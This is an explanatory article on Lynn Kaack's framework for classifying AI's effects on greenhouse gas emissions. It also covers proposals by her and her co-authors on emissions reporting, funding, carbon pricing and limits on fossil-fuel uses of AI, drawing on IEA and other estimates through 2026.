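# Lynn Kaack's policy proposals for steering AI toward climate goals

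## Lynn Kaack's work and her framework for AI's effects on emissions

Manufacturing the computers that run artificial intelligence and supplying them with electricity produces greenhouse gas emissions. People also use AI for tasks that raise or lower emissions, such as heating an office block or finding oil. Lynn Kaack, a Berlin researcher in computer science and public policy, and various co-authors have argued since 2020 that governments should shape both kinds of effect and pay particular attention to AI's uses. Their proposals include disclosure rules, research funding, carbon pricing and AI law, and are based on a framework for classifying AI's effects that Kaack and five others published in 2022.

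Kaack studied physics at the Freie Universität Berlin, then took a master's degree in machine learning and a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. She was a postdoctoral researcher in energy politics at ETH Zürich when the Hertie School, a graduate school of public policy in Berlin, announced her appointment as assistant professor of computer science and public policy (Hertie School, 2021). She leads the school's AI and Climate Technology Policy Group, according to re:publica's conference profile *Lynn Kaack*, and co-founded and chairs Climate Change AI, an organisation that supports work combining machine learning with climate action.

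Kaack's proposals appear in five co-written texts. The earliest, *Artificial Intelligence and Climate Change* (December 2020), is a short paper for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation. Kaack wrote it with the machine-learning researchers Priya Donti, Emma Strubell and David Rolnick, and it already included a list of policy levers. A comment on the draft EU AI Act followed in August 2021, and a report for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, in November 2021. In June 2022 the same four researchers published the framework in the journal *Nature Climate Change* with George Kamiya of the International Energy Agency (IEA) and Felix Creutzig of the Berlin climate institute MCC.

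The latest text, *Towards a Sustainable and Competitive AI Economy* (Gupta, Hacker and colleagues, 2026), presents the recommendations of a five-member expert panel that included Kaack and Strubell. Germany's environment ministry convened the panel in March 2025 (Hertie School, *Lynn Kaack advises federal officials on AI and sustainability*, 2026), and the panel delivered its recommendations in April 2026. It used the 2022 framework as its starting point.

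### Three kinds of effect

The 2022 paper deals with machine learning, the branch of AI in which software extracts patterns from data. Its six authors sorted the technology's effects on emissions into computing-related impacts, immediate application impacts and system-level impacts. They adapted this scheme from the distinction between direct and indirect effects that researchers on digital technology had long used. They conceded that the line between immediate and system-level impacts is hard to draw.

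Computing-related impacts are the emissions from the electricity that AI computation uses and from making and disposing of its hardware. Analysts can study these impacts one model at a time. Developers first try out many variants of a model, which may take thousands of runs. They then train the chosen variant by setting its parameters from data. Each later use of the trained model is called inference. A single inference uses less energy than either earlier stage, but a social media company may run billions of them a day, and at Facebook inference accounted for more of the carbon footprint of some applications than training did.

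Engineers can measure how much computation a model needs and compare it with the gain in accuracy. ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, needs about 4 billion arithmetic operations per picture and misclassifies 24.6% of pictures. The larger ResNet-152 lowers the error rate by 1.6 percentage points, to 23.0%, but needs about 11 billion operations, nearly three times as many. Hardware also causes embodied emissions, which come from extracting materials and manufacturing. These make up 40–80% of the lifetime emissions of laptops, phones and similar devices, but typically less than 10% for data centres.

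Immediate application impacts are the short-term changes in emissions that result from using AI for a task. Forecasts of solar output help grid operators run on more renewable power, and better control of heating and cooling saves around 10% of the energy in suitably equipped buildings, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. The same techniques also make it cheaper to extract oil and gas or to manage large herds of cattle. Often the same algorithm can serve both kinds of use, as with software that reads satellite images to estimate how much energy buildings use or to look for oil.

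System-level impacts occur when AI changes demand, habits, infrastructure or how a technology develops. In advertising, for example, recommender systems persuade people to buy more goods, which adds emissions. Kaack and her co-authors do not predict whether automatic translation or virtual reality will raise or lower emissions.

### Self-driving cars in all three categories

A self-driving car uses neural networks to detect obstacles. The electricity used to train and run these networks and the manufacture of the chips count as computing-related impacts. Software can brake and accelerate more efficiently than most people do, and computer-controlled trucks can follow each other closely enough to cut air resistance. The fuel saved on each trip is an immediate application impact. The IEA estimates that better routes and driving style improve efficiency by 5–10%.

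The system-level effect depends on how people respond. If car trips cost less and nobody has to steer, people may travel further or stop taking the train. Economists use the term "rebound effect" for extra consumption that results from an efficiency gain and cancels part or all of the saving. A car that uses 10% less energy per kilometre returns to its old total consumption if it travels just 11% further. The same effect occurs in a factory that uses its AI-enabled savings to produce more of the same goods.

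Lock-in, a slower effect, occurs when an early technology becomes so entrenched that better ones cannot displace it. For example, cities and freight companies might spend the next decades fitting their roads and depots to autonomous cars and trucks. Rail, buses and bicycles would then lack the space and investment to compete, even if they emitted far less. In 2022, Kaack and her co-authors presented this as a risk, not a forecast. Shared or electric vehicles would change the emissions comparison, and they noted that machine learning might also break a lock-in by giving a low-carbon technology an early lead.

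An engineer can measure how much electricity a self-driving car's computer uses and how much fuel the car saves on a test track. But researchers have to model the train journeys that passengers would have taken without self-driving cars, because no instrument records them.

### Are the largest effects the hardest to measure?

The 2022 paper extends this point to AI as a whole, with the central claim that the effects that are easiest to measure are probably not the largest. Kaack and colleagues had used stronger wording in 2020, when they expected applications to have "much larger effects" on emissions than AI's own energy use, in both directions. In 2022 the six authors wrote only "likely". Kaack was more cautious still when the Hertie School announced the paper, calling the easily measured impacts "not necessarily those with the largest impacts".

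The evidence was good for one side of the comparison, the emissions from computing. The whole digital sector, including data centres, networks and devices, emitted about 700 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2020, around 1.4% of the world total. Cloud and hyperscale data centres, the very large facilities where Kaack and her co-authors assumed most machine learning ran, accounted for 0.1–0.2% of the world total. Machine learning was probably less than a quarter of their workload, which would put its share of world emissions below 0.05%. Carnegie Mellon University's *A Critical Window To Align ML With Climate Change Mitigation* (2022) gave the same ceiling, with a warning that fast-growing models might change it. Even this figure was less certain than it looked, because data-centre operators did not publish the share of machine learning and Kaack and her co-authors had to infer it from statistics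 on cloud services and internet traffic.

The only overall estimates of how AI applications affect emissions came from companies that sell AI services, and these estimates were not peer-reviewed or published with full methods. Cattle farming alone causes about 9% of global emissions, so a tool that enlarged it by 1% would add 0.09% to the global total, more than all machine-learning computation did at the time. This is a strong reason to think that the effects of applications could be larger than those of computing, but it does not show that they are. Kaack and her co-authors judged that they are larger, and the paper's main diagram reflects that judgement with an arrow, marked with increasing effect on emissions, that runs from computing towards system-level change.

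The claim also concerns gross effects, so large emissions cuts in one place and large increases in another might nearly cancel, leaving a net effect smaller than the footprint of the computers. This was still unsettled in 2026, when Gupta and colleagues wrote that no robust estimates existed for the damage done by harmful applications or by AI-driven growth in consumption.

### Computing since ChatGPT

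OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the paper appeared, and the figures for computing are now out of date. The Böll Foundation paper had cited an IEA figure that all data centres used around 1% of the world's electricity. In 2025 they consumed 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which was 28,600 TWh according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency expects data centres to consume 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity.

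In its 2025 analysis, the IEA estimated that data centres emit about 180 million tonnes of CO2, or 0.5% of global CO2 emissions from burning fuel. The difference between this share and the older 0.1–0.2% doesn't show that the footprint tripled, because the newer figure covers all data centres rather than just the big ones and is a share of CO2 from fuel rather than of all greenhouse gases. It also leaves out hardware manufacture and backup generators. AI accounts for only part of the data centres' load, and the size of that part is unknown.

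The growth rate of data centres' energy use has changed more clearly than its level. Between 2010 and 2018 the workload of the world's data centres rose by 550% and their energy use by only 6%, because operators moved to larger sites and better equipment. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their electricity use rose by 17% in 2025 alone, and by 50% in AI-focused data centres, while world electricity demand grew by 3%. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but more people use AI, and they use it for heavier work. Generating a video or running an agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) can take hundreds or thousands of times the energy of a simple text answer. Gupta and colleagues also see a rebound effect within the computing category, since companies use efficiency gains to build larger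 models and deploy AI more widely.

This growth somewhat weakens the claim that applications matter more, but the best available comparison still favours it. The IEA calculated that wide adoption of existing AI applications could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, which is four times what data centres would emit that year in its base case and three times what they would emit in its high-growth case. According to Axios's *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025), the agency equated this cut to around 5% of energy-related emissions and said it falls far short of what is needed to address climate change.

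But the 1,400 million tonnes are a potential saving, whereas the data-centre emissions are projected from current trends. The IEA sees no momentum that would ensure such wide adoption, and warns that the total effect could be marginal, or that rebound effects such as a shift from public transport to autonomous cars could cancel it. If companies and households realise only a quarter of the potential, the savings match data-centre emissions in the base case. The calculation also excludes harmful uses, which would make the gross effect of applications larger and the net saving smaller.

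In 2022 computing's emissions were so small that almost any noticeable effect of AI in farming, transport or industry would have exceeded them. That is no longer quite true, and the margin depends on forecasts that vary widely. Gupta and colleagues cite a review, co-written by Kamiya, in which estimates of data-centre electricity use in 2030 range from 210 TWh to nearly 8,000 TWh. At 2024 emissions per kilowatt-hour, the highest estimate would mean roughly 3,500 million tonnes of CO2, far more than the IEA's estimate of potential savings. The agency considers aggressive near-term growth less likely than before, because chips, turbines and grid connections are scarce. Under its central projection, AI's gross effects in other sectors probably still outweigh computing's own emissions.

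The German panel called the computing costs of AI "substantial and growing", and eight of its twelve main recommendations concern the energy use of models or the building and supply of data centres. It also repeated the earlier point that most discussion overlooks what people use AI for.

### The table of policy levers

Kaack and her 2022 co-authors collected their policy proposals in one table. One column holds levers that act on computing, the other those that act on applications, with immediate and system-level impacts taken together. Some entries span both, carbon pricing among them. The rows separate governments from companies. For governments there are six groups:

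- economic instruments
- research, development and demonstration
- regulation
- best practices and standards
- monitoring and reporting
- capacity building, which means expertise in public bodies and climate-related organisations

Companies have a single group, corporate climate action, with entries that range from buying low-carbon electricity to avoiding applications that drive emissions up.

Every entry also has a readiness grade. The top grade is for policies that already exist or are ready to implement, such as efficiency standards for data-centre hardware. Governments can develop others today, including mandatory reporting on the emissions of AI uses. A few entries need more analysis first, including technology assessment that would bring climate effects into the regulation of new AI-driven products like self-driving cars.

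The policy levers tend to be graded less ready where AI's effects on emissions are harder to measure. Nearly all the levers for computing alone are ready, while those for applications are spread over all three grades, and technology assessment, the lever aimed most directly at system-level impacts, still needs analysis. Carbon pricing is the main exception, since the authors graded it ready and expected it to curb rebound effects as well. In MCC's *Climate research now looks at the carbon footprint of artificial intelligence* (2022), Kaack explained that if researchers could quantify how individual AI services change emissions, governments could introduce reporting obligations, decide what to fund and reward the applications that help.

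## Measuring and disclosing AI's energy use and emissions

Kaack and her co-authors want companies to report both the energy that AI computation uses and how AI applications affect emissions elsewhere. Companies can measure the energy directly, but they can only estimate an application's effect on emissions, because it depends on what would have happened without AI.

### Measuring computation

The 2022 paper describes two ways to estimate AI's energy use. In the bottom-up approach, an analyst adds up the energy used to develop, train and run a single model. This requires knowing the hardware and its location, how often the developer retrains the model and how many times people use it. In the top-down approach, the analyst multiplies the electricity use of whole data centres by the share of their load that is due to AI.

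*Climate Change and AI* (Clutton-Brock, Rolnick and colleagues, 2021), a Global Partnership on AI report, proposes that organisations using AI systems report the bottom-up data. Data-centre operators would report how much of their load goes to each type of computing and, within AI, to development, training and inference. Kaack was one of the report's four lead authors.

The usual bottom-up calculation for training appears in ITU's *Measuring what matters* (2025), a review by the UN's telecommunications agency:

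- energy (kWh) = power draw of the chips (kW) × training time (hours) × utilisation rate
- emissions (kg) = energy × PUE × grid emissions per kWh

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. A PUE of 1.2 means cooling and other overheads add 20% to the electricity the computers use.

In an invented example, a developer trains a model for 30 days on 1,000 chips that each draw 0.7 kW, at 80% utilisation. The chips use about 403,000 kWh, and with a PUE of 1.2 the data centre uses 484,000 kWh. At ITU's approximate grid figures, this would cause 24 tonnes of emissions in France and 387 tonnes in Poland. To allocate training emissions to each later use, the analyst divides the total by the expected number of uses. The Polish total comes to 0.4 grams per answer if the model gives a billion answers, and 4 grams if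 it gives 100 million.

Analysts often lack the data they need to measure AI's energy use and emissions. ITU found that many studies estimate running time and power draw instead of using meter readings, and often leave out the memory, networks and other equipment around the chips. Most also omit model development, although its repeated training runs can emit more than the final one. Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2026) report in *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* that final training runs used 5.7% of OpenAI's compute budget in 2024, compared with 64.5% for research and development. Philipp Hacker, who sat on the German expert panel with Kaack, is a co-author.

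Bottom-up figures can show whether a larger model is worth its extra computation. Over 1,000 pictures, the image classifier ResNet-152 makes 16 fewer mistakes than the smaller ResNet-50 but performs 7 trillion more operations, or more than 400 billion per mistake avoided. It also takes 150 milliseconds per picture instead of 65. The improvement might justify the extra time and computation for medical scans but not for sorting holiday photos. The number of operations is only a rough guide to energy use, since the energy per operation depends on the hardware and the algorithm.

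The top-down route does not require data on every model, but even the totals for data centres are uncertain. *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) reports a Harvard estimate that 403 of the largest US data centres used 82 TWh of electricity between May 2024 and April 2025 and caused 25.7 million tonnes of CO2 emissions, two to three times what earlier studies had found. AI would account for 16 TWh of that electricity if it made up a fifth of the load, and 41 TWh if it made up half. According to Marketplace's *California wants receipts on AI’s impact on climate change* (2026), researchers cannot always tell whether a data centre is running AI or streaming films.

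### Baselines for applications

To estimate the effect of an AI application, an analyst has to choose a baseline, or counterfactual, that describes what would have happened without the application.

A hypothetical office building uses 1,000 MWh of energy a year. AI control of the heating and cooling cuts this by 15%, to 850 MWh, whereas ordinary controls would have cut it by 10%, to 900 MWh. The saving due to the AI is therefore 50 MWh. If lower bills lead the tenants to turn up the heating and use another 20 MWh, subtracting all of this rebound would leave a saving of 30 MWh. But ordinary controls would have lowered bills too, so a careful analyst would subtract only the additional rebound, along with the electricity the AI uses.

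The 15% figure is right if the owner would otherwise have installed nothing. Kaack and her 2022 co-authors let the baseline depend on the purpose of the analysis. It might be a different algorithm, a simpler statistical method or a human decision, or, where AI makes something possible for the first time, a world without it. But a company that sells AI controls has a reason to prefer the baseline that yields 15%. Clutton-Brock and colleagues wanted reports to state their methods and assumptions, and proposed a "playbook" of established methods, because every such estimate also requires knowledge of the sector.

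An estimate for a whole economy is harder still, because the analyst needs to know how many buildings use such controls and what the others have. In 2022, Kaack and her co-authors suggested classifying AI uses in detail, so that researchers could apply case-study results to similar projects. They also suggested using surveys or expert judgement where data are missing.

Many companies could not produce even the 5-point figure for their own products. Kaack and her 2022 co-authors therefore accept order-of-magnitude or qualitative reports from AI suppliers where better numbers are infeasible. A regulator can still learn from such a report whether a tool probably raises or lowers emissions, and whether the effect is closer to a hundred tonnes or a million. Such a report also helps when customers use one algorithm for opposite purposes, such as mapping buildings' energy use and looking for oil,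 because the algorithm's own electricity use would not reveal the difference. But nobody can add up qualitative reports, and a company can easily write a flattering one. Kaack and her co-authors warned that firms could use AI projects to make the whole company look greener than it is.

### The German panel's reporting proposals

In April 2026, Gupta and colleagues turned these ideas into more detailed demands. They wanted the data to serve energy forecasters, governments, and buyers deciding whether to use AI and which model to choose.

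Under their proposals, providers of AI models would use a common method to measure the energy of development, training and inference, on standard tasks or benchmarks so that buyers can compare the results. The panel insists on including inference because increasing evidence suggests that it accounts for most of a model's lifetime energy use. Inference energy also varies widely between models, which a figure for training alone would not show. In tests by AI Energy Score, a project supported by the companies Hugging Face and Salesforce, reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer, used on average 30 times as much energy as other models. Some used 150 to 700 times as much as the model on which their developers had based them, partly because, as Ebert and colleagues explain, reasoning models produce 300 to 800 times as much text.

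AI providers would publish figures on their models' energy use and emissions. They would also give these figures to companies that build products on the models, because those companies need them to calculate their own scope 3 emissions. Independent auditors would check the figures, since a company reporting on itself may underestimate them.

The panel wants data-centre operators to report training and inference separately and to base their figures on twelve months of actual operation. Many now submit design values, which can be far from reality. Dutch data centres, for example, run at about a third of their nominal capacity. The panel also wants operators to report absolute consumption alongside efficiency ratios such as PUE, which can improve while electricity use rises. A data centre whose computers use 10 GWh a year at a PUE of 1.5 consumes 15 GWh in total. If the operator doubles the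 computing load and improves the PUE to 1.2, the total rises by 60% to 24 GWh.

The demand for separate training and inference figures has a large exception. In Germany, the country for which the panel wrote, most data centres are co-location sites, where a property company runs the building and rents space and power to other firms. These operators often cannot see what their tenants compute, so Gupta and colleagues would allow exemptions for them. Tenants would have to report how much of their contracted electricity they use, but that figure doesn't show how much goes to AI. The exemption could therefore remove much of the German data that the top-down route needs.

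The panel proposes a central database of AI applications. Organisations that deploy public-facing models would regularly report what percentage of use falls into each category. Researchers could combine these percentages with studies of individual applications to model the effects on a sector or the whole economy.

This would supply some of the missing adoption data, but an application's share of AI use is a poor guide to its share of emissions. One analysis that helps a company find an oil field may lead to more emissions than millions of homework questions. The restriction to public-facing models is another weakness. Gupta and colleagues write that almost all climate applications use specialised models rather than generative AI, and a factory or grid operator usually runs such models internally.

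The panel's main evidence that current data are inadequate is that forecasts of data-centre electricity use in 2030 differ almost 40-fold. Better reporting would give forecasters a common starting point, but it could not resolve their disagreements about future demand, which account for much of the difference.

### What AI companies had disclosed by late 2026

Google and the French developer Mistral have published figures for individual queries. Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, but the median doesn't show how much energy the heavier prompts used. Ebert and colleagues criticise both companies for withholding total usage and the characteristics of a representative prompt, which makes the figures hard to compare or scale up.

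Without published data, ChatGPT's energy use is hard to estimate. OpenAI had released no figure for its reasoning models, but outside researchers estimated that GPT-5, its 2025 model, used an average of 18 Wh for a medium-length exchange. ChatGPT handled roughly 2.5 billion requests a day, which would use about 0.2 TWh a year at Google's figure and about 16 TWh at the researchers' estimate. The two figures describe different products and come from different methods, so neither can be taken as ChatGPT's actual energy use.

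Google and Microsoft publish their total emissions, but Eric Masanet, who studies data centres at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Marketplace that most or all of the industry's reports don't list AI separately. OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed even their total emissions by August 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs* (2026). In November, the climate campaigner Joshi wrote in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had never published any energy or emissions data.

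California's first deadline for scope 1 and 2 reports fell that same week, for companies that do at least a billion dollars of business in the state. Marketplace reported that about 2,500 companies were covered, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Hours before the deadline, a federal appeals court upheld the requirement for these reports but ruled against the one for supply-chain (scope 3) reports, due in 2027. The ruling matters more for AI developers than for most firms, because computing rented from a cloud provider can count as scope 3. A developer could therefore comply fully and still leave out much of the energy used to train and run its models. Scope 1 and 2 totals also don't separate training from inference.

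Voluntary commitments have added little so far. The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, which negotiators launched at the UN's COP31 climate talks in Turkey in November 2026, calls for openness about data centres' power use, water use and emissions. It creates no obligations and leaves common measurement methods for later. Large US technology companies gave it little support, according to bdnews24's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026).

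Outsiders have tried to estimate the energy use of models whose developers do not allow direct measurement. In September 2026 Sustainable AI Group, which offers emissions data for company inventories, launched a method for this called CLEER. The group's researchers measured open models on known hardware in more than 2,400 test runs. They match each closed model to the open models that perform most similarly, and use the measurements of those open models to estimate its energy use.

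Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* counts idle capacity, cooling and embodied emissions as well as the chips, so it covers more than many of the estimates that ITU reviewed. But similar performance does not guarantee similar hardware or design. The emissions figures also depend on the assumed power source, which by default is on-site gas generation at 640 grams per kWh, almost 13 times ITU's figure for the French grid.

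All these figures concern computing. In 2021, Clutton-Brock and colleagues had already warned that some companies may have an interest in talking about how efficient their computers are to avoid questions about what customers use the algorithms for.

### Standards for application effects

Standards bodies have concentrated on computing as well. ITU's review divides AI's footprint into training, inference and the supply chain, with no stage for the effects of using AI. It found no common approach to benchmarking emissions, even for training. Some studies report emissions per unit of text and others per training cycle, and they define the start of training differently. General life-cycle standards for digital technology already existed when the 2022 paper called on specialists to extend them to AI.

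The IEA has gone further than ITU, but its estimate covers what AI applications could save by 2035, not what AI has already saved. Gupta and colleagues write that all available estimates of AI's potential to reduce emissions rest on modellers' rough assumptions and "lack empirical grounding". To replace those assumptions, researchers would need data on who uses AI, what they use it for, and what they would otherwise have done. The proposed database would collect some of the data on users and uses, but none on what users would otherwise have done.

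In their 2021 report, Kaack and her co-authors asked governments to pay for research on assessment methods and for impartial third parties to apply them throughout an AI system's life, from planning to deployment.

### Objections to reporting

Assessments take time and money, and Clutton-Brock and colleagues conceded that for many AI systems the costs might outweigh the benefits. They asked for a procedure to decide which systems need an assessment, with voluntary reports for the rest, but did not propose a threshold. The EU has one for data centres, where only sites of 500 kilowatts or more report to its central database.

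Gupta and colleagues propose funding pilot projects to help companies with assessments, and they expect carbon pricing to make many reporting duties unnecessary. They also point out that data-centre operators already track much of the necessary data. The cost objection is therefore weak for a large data centre. It is much stronger for a small manufacturer that runs a fault-detection model on an ordinary computer and would have to construct a baseline to measure what may be a tiny effect.

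AI companies also cite trade secrets as a reason not to disclose energy data, which can give competitors clues about the size of a model. The German panel judges that the need for the data outweighs this disadvantage, though it does not estimate the commercial damage. For data centres, it would accept publication of aggregated data, with full access for auditors where confidentiality is a concern. Google and Mistral have published figures per query, which suggests that companies can tolerate some disclosure. Total usage is probably more sensitive, but it is the figure researchers most need to calculate total emissions.

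A company can lower its reported emissions by moving its computation to a cloud provider, even if actual emissions stay the same. The emissions from that electricity move from the company's scope 2 to its scope 3, and the provider counts them in its own scope 2. Kaack and her co-authors warned in 2022 against "hiding" emissions this way, and the 2021 report recommended that governments include cloud computing in their reporting rules.

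Solving this problem requires mandatory scope 3 reporting and cloud providers that give customers usable emissions figures. California was due to require these reports from 2027, but a court blocked the requirement. The state can still appeal to the US Supreme Court. Even with such rules, a regulator could not calculate total emissions by adding up company reports, because cloud providers and their customers would both count the same emissions.

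The last objection is that the numbers are too uncertain to act on. Clutton-Brock and colleagues expected mandatory reporting to improve measurement methods, since companies would have to practise them. Until then, how much uncertainty a government can accept depends on how it uses the numbers. For example, an estimate accurate to an order of magnitude is enough to decide which uses of AI to examine more closely.

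Counting AI's emissions savings against data-centre emissions is not enough, although Masanet says the industry prefers accounting that includes AI's benefits to society. Simon Stiell, the UN climate chief, rejected this approach at the launch of the Antalya pledge: "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now." Payments for each tonne saved would need the most reliable figures. In the office-building example, the supplier could triple its payment by persuading the government that the owner would otherwise have installed no controls.

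## Fossil-fuel uses of AI, public funding and carbon pricing

In 2020 Kaack and colleagues described how oil and gas companies use AI to find and model deposits, expand pipelines, improve refining and market their products. This can raise emissions directly by increasing extraction. It can also make fossil fuels more competitive and so slow the move to low-carbon technologies.

Geologists look for deposits by sending sound waves underground and turning the echoes into a three-dimensional picture. AI can cut the time needed to process the data from a year to about two weeks, according to Boston Consulting Group figures in Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. Common Dreams reports that the Norwegian company Equinor attributes 27 discoveries to AI and new seismic technology, but this count doesn't separate the two.

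AI also lets companies recover more from known fields, partly because a deposit becomes worth extracting once extracting it costs less than the fuel sells for. The IEA estimates that AI could add 5% to technically recoverable reserves and cut the cost of deepwater drilling by 10%, according to DIGIT. For the United States, IET's *AI could drive more fossil fuel emissions than it avoids* cites a higher estimate from Goldman Sachs, which expects AI to cut the cost of new wells by about 30% and add 8–20% to recoverable oil, or 10 to 30 billion barrels.

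Two texts that Kaack co-wrote use the same figure, $425 billion by 2025, to mean different things. In 2020, Kaack and colleagues wrote that AI and other digital technologies could generate up to that much "value" for the oil and gas sector, citing a 2017 report. In 2021, Clutton-Brock and colleagues called it an estimate of AI's contribution to the industry's "profits", citing a market-research firm. The 2020 wording is safer to quote, because value can include benefits that never reach a company's profits, and an unknown part of it comes from other technologies such as sensors. Both versions were forecasts, and neither includes an estimate of how much extra fuel companies would produce.

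### From extra barrels to extra emissions

In 2019 Microsoft announced that it would supply sensors, cloud computing and data analysis to XTO Energy, an ExxonMobil subsidiary that produces shale oil in the Permian Basin in the United States. Microsoft said the system could raise output by 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Roussilhe, Dromard and Mitra (2026), in *Counting own goals*, converted this claim into emissions. They assumed 15% downtime and used the US Environmental Protection Agency's figure of 431.87 kg of CO2 per barrel:

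- extra barrels = 50,000 × 365 × 0.85 = 15.5 million a year
- emissions = 15.5 million × 431.87 kg = 6.7 million tonnes a year

This equals 43% of the emissions Microsoft reported for 2024 after subtracting credit for its renewable electricity purchases. But the 50,000-barrel figure is a seller's forecast, and AI was at most one part of the system.

The calculation also assumes that no other company produces less oil as a result. But extra oil lowers the price slightly, so buyers use more and rival producers cut back. Only the additional use raises emissions. For a small change in supply, if a given fall in price leads buyers to use b more barrels and rivals to produce r fewer, the share of the extra oil that adds to consumption is b / (b + r).

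| Rivals' response compared with buyers' | Share of extra output displaced | Net emissions per year |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 0% | 6.7 million tonnes |
| Equally strong | 50% | 3.3 million tonnes |
| Twice as strong | 67% | 2.2 million tonnes |
| Nine times as strong | 90% | 0.7 million tonnes |

The results differ tenfold, even though the wells and the software are the same in every row. If the oil-exporting countries in OPEC cut their output by the full amount to defend the price, the result would be close to zero. The table also treats all barrels as equal, although shale oil takes more energy to extract than conventional oil.

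When AI lowers costs for the whole fossil-fuel industry, displacement between producers matters less because rivals also have a reason to expand. *Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) models such a case. With no carbon price, a 1% rise in the productivity of fossil energy lowers its price by about 0.9%, and both companies and households emit more. Renewable energy use also rises slightly because the economy grows.

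### Estimates for the whole industry

In August 2026, four months after Gupta and colleagues noted the lack of robust figures, Will and Holly Alpine, Nathan Geldner and Maksym Chepeliev published an estimate in the journal *npj Climate Action*. The Alpines are former Microsoft employees who run a campaign against using AI to expand fossil-fuel production.

*Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions* converts data and forecasts on how AI affects fossil and renewable energy companies into productivity gains. It enters these gains into a model of the world economy, which calculates how prices, demand and investment respond. The model therefore includes displacement, which the XTO calculation leaves out. In the model, productivity gains in fossil fuels alone added 0.6–2.4 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. When both industries adopted AI at about the same pace,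 the net increase was 0.47–1.8 billion tonnes, or 1.2–4.8% of energy-related emissions in 2024.

To keep emissions flat, AI would have to improve the productivity of renewables four to five times as much as that of fossil fuels. One reason is that fossil fuels supply over 80% of the world's primary energy. Another is that oil companies can use AI at existing fields immediately, whereas renewable energy companies must first build new plants and grid connections. Holly Alpine told Axios that, in the 64 scenarios, emissions fell only where AI did not improve fossil-fuel productivity (*AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions*, 2026).

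The result depends on the size of the assumed gains, and the oil industry has a history of optimistic forecasts about digital technology. Roussilhe and colleagues cite a review that found few digital technologies had matured in the industry in 20 years. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie has claimed that AI-powered analysis could unlock 470 to 1,000 billion more barrels from existing fields. Spread over the years to 2050, the upper figure would roughly double world oil production. Roussilhe and colleagues calculated the resulting emissions and called them "unrealistic, or even absurd".

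The Alpine model also leaves out methane and any breakthrough in clean technology. Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute, who advised the authors, told Axios that he didn't know how anyone could model such breakthroughs. Brian Janous, a former Microsoft colleague of Holly Alpine who now runs a data-centre developer, expects clean technology to win anyway and would rather focus on using AI to speed its progress.

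A 2025 study from the Grantham Research Institute and the consultancy Systemiq supports the optimists. LSE's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* reports the study's estimate that AI in power, transport and food could save 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year by 2035. That is more than the highest Alpine figure, but like the IEA's estimate it is only a potential saving, and the study compares it with the power consumption of data centres. The Alpine study makes it plausible that AI in oil and gas causes more emissions than data centres do, but it is a less reliable guide to the size of the difference.

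### Reporting, refusing and limiting

Reporting by AI suppliers is the mildest remedy, and the Alpines also call for transparency as a first step. But XTO's supplier could report either 6.7 million or 0.7 million tonnes for the same project, depending on the displacement rate it chose, so even order-of-magnitude reports would need a common rule on displacement.

AI suppliers could go further by changing their business models to avoid uses that raise emissions. The 2022 paper graded this measure as ready to implement. It might cost suppliers little. Roussilhe and colleagues found that an average of 2% of the digital sector's sales went to oil and gas between 2000 and 2022, though their data also include telecommunications and printing. But in 2022 digital companies sold more than four times as much to oil and gas as to renewable and nuclear energy.

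Microsoft has announced no such change. When Inside Climate News reported the Alpine study, a company spokesperson spoke of progress that "balances today's energy needs with the innovation required for tomorrow", which sets no limit on oil contracts. If one supplier withdrew, oil companies would turn to its competitors unless its tools were hard to replace.

Clutton-Brock and colleagues wrote that public funding of AI designed for oil and gas extraction "would seem inappropriate". They did not urge a ban and accepted that governments might not want to restrict such uses directly. Withholding public funding would hardly affect large private oil companies, which can pay for AI themselves. The consultancy Rystad Energy expects digital technology and AI to create close to $500 billion in value for oil and gas producers between 2026 and 2030. The recommendation would matter more if it covered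 state-owned companies, such as Saudi Aramco and Equinor, but it mentions only direct government funding.

Legal limits on a sector's emissions are the strongest remedy on the 2022 list. A limit on emissions from oil production would cover gas flaring and the fuel that companies burn at the well. Most of a barrel's emissions come later, when customers burn the oil, so the limits would also have to cover power stations, vehicles and boilers. They would then apply regardless of what software the producer had used, and regulators would not need to work out AI's share of the emissions.

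### AI that finds gas leaks

The same industry uses AI to reduce its emissions. Satellites and drones can locate leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. JPT, a petroleum engineers' magazine, describes services that measure these leaks at individual sites and across whole regions. A ban on selling AI to oil companies would also stop this work.

A funding rule can allow leak detection and exclude exploration, because the two tasks are easy to tell apart. Predictive maintenance is harder to classify. Software that warns of a failing valve may prevent a leak, but it also keeps the well running. If it cut downtime on XTO's 50,000 barrels a day from 15% to 10%, the wells would produce another 900,000 barrels a year. Burning them would emit about 390,000 tonnes of CO2, before subtracting emissions from any other oil they displaced, so the net effect depends on how much methane leakage the software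 prevents. A funding agency could ask applicants for figures on both the added CO2 and the avoided methane.

### What governments could fund

Kaack and her co-authors have written more about what governments should fund than about what they should refuse to fund. In 2020 they called for applied research that combines computer science with fields such as engineering and urban planning. In 2021 Clutton-Brock and colleagues advised governments to choose projects for climate impact rather than technical novelty. Under their proposal, applicants would have to compare AI with a simple alternative, and funders would welcome well-tested negative results.

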